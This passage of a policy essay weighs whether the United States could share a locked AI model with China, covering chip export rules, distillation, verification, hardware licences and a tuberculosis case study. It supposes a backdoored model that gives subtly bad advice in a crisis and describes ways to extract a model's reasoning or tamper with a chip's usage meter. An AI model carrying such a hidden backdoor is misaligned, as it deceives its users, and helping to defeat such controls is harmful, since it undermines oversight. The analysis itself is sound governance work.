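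The rule also formally removed most of the abandoned 2025 framework for AI exports, including its special category for model weights. The US government has tightened its control of chips while dropping a control designed for models. It could still try to block a particular transfer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The restrictions seem to be hurting Chinese developers. Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Both accounts come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Z.AI released a smaller model in November, which it says performs as well as models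 several times its size.

At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also established a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

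Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their announcements so far concern communication and restraint, not access to each other's models.

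### Why an adversary might refuse

An adversary offered a sealed system would first worry about a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets the supplier spy on or sabotage it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a recipient checking a rival's hardware must confirm that the chips match their published design and that the design contains nothing harmful. One method is to strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and scan them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across, so this may be slow.

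An encrypted model is harder for its recipient to check than a chip. The encryption that stops China from copying the weights would also stop it from testing them for hidden behaviour, such as giving subtly bad advice in a crisis. The supplier can reassure China by decrypting the weights, but China could then copy them.

The recipient would also worry about a cut-off like the one Britain experienced in June 2026. China remembers that Moscow promised it a sample atomic bomb and never sent it. Like an ally's intelligence agency, the recipient would also be reluctant to let the supplier read its requests.

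An adversary that builds its own AI or copies a foreign model doesn't have to accept inspectors or an expiry date. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, AsiaOne reports. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a Chinese model.

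But the same researchers warned that relying too heavily on copying could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Officials in Washington believe industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. American companies are also making copying harder. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic stopped users in October from editing a conversation's history, which was a way to extract the model's reasoning. If copying becomes difficult enough, a restricted but legal supply might look more attractive, though the chips in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing would still give up a lot to avoid depending on one.

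### What could replace alliance trust

A neutral host in a third country would run the model, answer the adversary's requests, and switch the model off only under rules that both sides had accepted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a data centre that rivals could both trust, perhaps in a neutral country, though for checking each other's AI work rather than for sharing a model. Both sides would have to be confident that none of the many companies behind the chips had introduced a vulnerability. Processors with open designs are easier to check but far slower than the best AI chips, and establishing confidence could take years of joint work. Under the November rule, a Swiss data centre that wanted to use American chips to serve Chinese companies on any scale would also need the US government's permission, which would make it much less neutral.

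An outside inspectorate would be less provocative than the supplier's own officials. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors could count chips and check what data centres were running, but they could only report a breach, not stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that any form of verification needs a penalty, such as blocking further chip sales. That is a weak threat against a country that is already refusing chips. The United Nations Security Council could not easily impose a stronger penalty, because the United States and China both have vetoes.

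The recipient would hand over a deposit of money or something else of value and lose it if it broke the terms. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed hostages and bonds in 1960 as ways for parties who distrust each other to make believable promises. The Emirates' promise to finance data centres in America is a mild version of a deposit between partners. Under reciprocal access, each side would let the other use one of its systems and could withdraw that access in response to a breach.

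Deposits are hard to enforce fairly because distillation is hard to prove. A supplier holding the deposit could invent a breach, and a recipient could deny a real one. An independent arbitrator would face the same lack of evidence. The deposit would also have to be worth more than the abilities the recipient could copy, and nobody can price those reliably because models improve so fast.

The last substitute is hardware that stops working unless the supplier renews its permission. A locked model's key controls only that model, whereas a chip licence controls the chip whatever it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a licence could work:

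1. The supplier signs a licence for a fixed amount of use with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key in tamper-resistant memory, so its operator cannot forge a licence.
2. Every licence has a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. This stops the operator from reusing old licences.
3. The licence names a single chip, so the operator cannot share it among several.
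4. A meter records how much the chip has done, so that the chip can stop when the licence runs out.

The meter is a weak point because someone who tampered with it, perhaps while the chip was switched off, could keep using the chip without paying for more use. As with a locked model, an adversary's laboratories would have plenty of time to try. The politics are just as difficult, because a licence that worked would let a rival switch off the recipient's computers.

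### Positions on sharing AI with rivals

People who favour sharing across blocs argue that a country will keep more promises if it has something to lose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals to offer countries joint research laboratories and a share of AI resources if they join a safety treaty. Citing Dennis and colleagues, it notes that leading states might agree to this partly to gain a bigger share of the world market. The resource-sharing offers are aimed mainly at countries without advanced AI of their own, so they would do less to persuade China. A joint laboratory might interest China more because each side would see some of the other's work, but that would also make it hard to keep secrets there.

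In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour deterrence. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give one state dominance, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they think fear of this can restrain the great powers. They have little faith in treaties without a threat of force. They also reject the argument that American companies should sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries.

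But their policy of denial chiefly targets terrorists and small pariah states. They think great powers share an interest in keeping advanced chips from such groups, which leaves room for the United States and China to cooperate on tracking the chips. There is much less room for sharing models, because a government that expected sabotage would be foolish to install its rival's sealed machines in its own data centres. Deterrence is also risky, because a state that misjudged a rival's project could start a war by attacking it.

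A more sceptical position is that agreements between allies offer no guidance for dealing with enemies. The nuclear record largely supports this, since none of the recipients on Kroenig's list began as its supplier's enemy. Bessent came close to this position after Shenzhen when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The sceptics are right to doubt an adversary's promises, but they have less reason to doubt limits built into the technology or its delivery. A welded reactor is as hard for an adversary to open as for an ally, and staged delivery kept nuclear components out of North Korea. But a model's answers can reveal how to build another model each time someone uses it, whereas running a welded reactor doesn't reveal how to build another reactor.

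### A locked model for one civilian use

Suppose the United States offers China a locked copy of a leading American model for research on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The model would run on machines in a separate building in China, its key would expire after thirty days, and the software would block questions on other subjects.

China could not qualify as an ally, so American officials would have to judge the project instead. They could insist on a civilian medical institute and exclude military partners. The research would still carry some risk, because some knowledge about defeating resistant bacteria can also be used to make bacteria more dangerous.

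The two sides would next have to agree on the form of the transfer. China would want to examine the machines, and the United States would refuse to reveal the weights. As a compromise, the United States might ship extra machines and let Chinese experts choose some at random to take apart. This would partly reassure China about the chips but not about the model. The talks could easily end here, and an outsider might see only machines in a warehouse awaiting import approval.

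If China accepted, the restriction on onward transfer would probably fail first. With 1,000 researchers each asking 100 questions a day, the project would take only 160 days to reach 16 million exchanges, the number Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using to copy its models. The Shanghai researchers used only about 5,000 selected answers, and this project would produce that many answers in 72 minutes. A limit of 1,000 questions a day would extend that to five days, but would allow each researcher only one question a day. The subject filter would help more, because most of what China could copy would be about tuberculosis, though some of the model's general research skill would probably be copied too.

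| Failure | What American officials might notice | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China never installs the machines | Import approval does not arrive | The experts need longer to check them |
| Researchers distil the model | A Chinese model becomes unusually good at similar work | Chinese engineers improved it themselves |
| Someone opens a machine | It goes silent or fails a remote check, unless the attacker has stolen its keys | A power cut or a fault |
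| Researchers misuse the model | Questions drift towards making bacteria more dangerous | They are studying how resistance develops |

Distillation would be especially hard to prove, because China could train a model on the original's answers without unsealing any machine or asking about anything but tuberculosis. By the time a similar Chinese model appeared, withdrawing the original would achieve little.

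The United States could let the key lapse in a crisis, and the model would stop within thirty days. But a government prepared to risk war over Taiwan would not back down to save a medical research tool, and the United States would take the blame for interrupting the research. A model that ran China's power grid would give the United States far more leverage, so China would never accept one.
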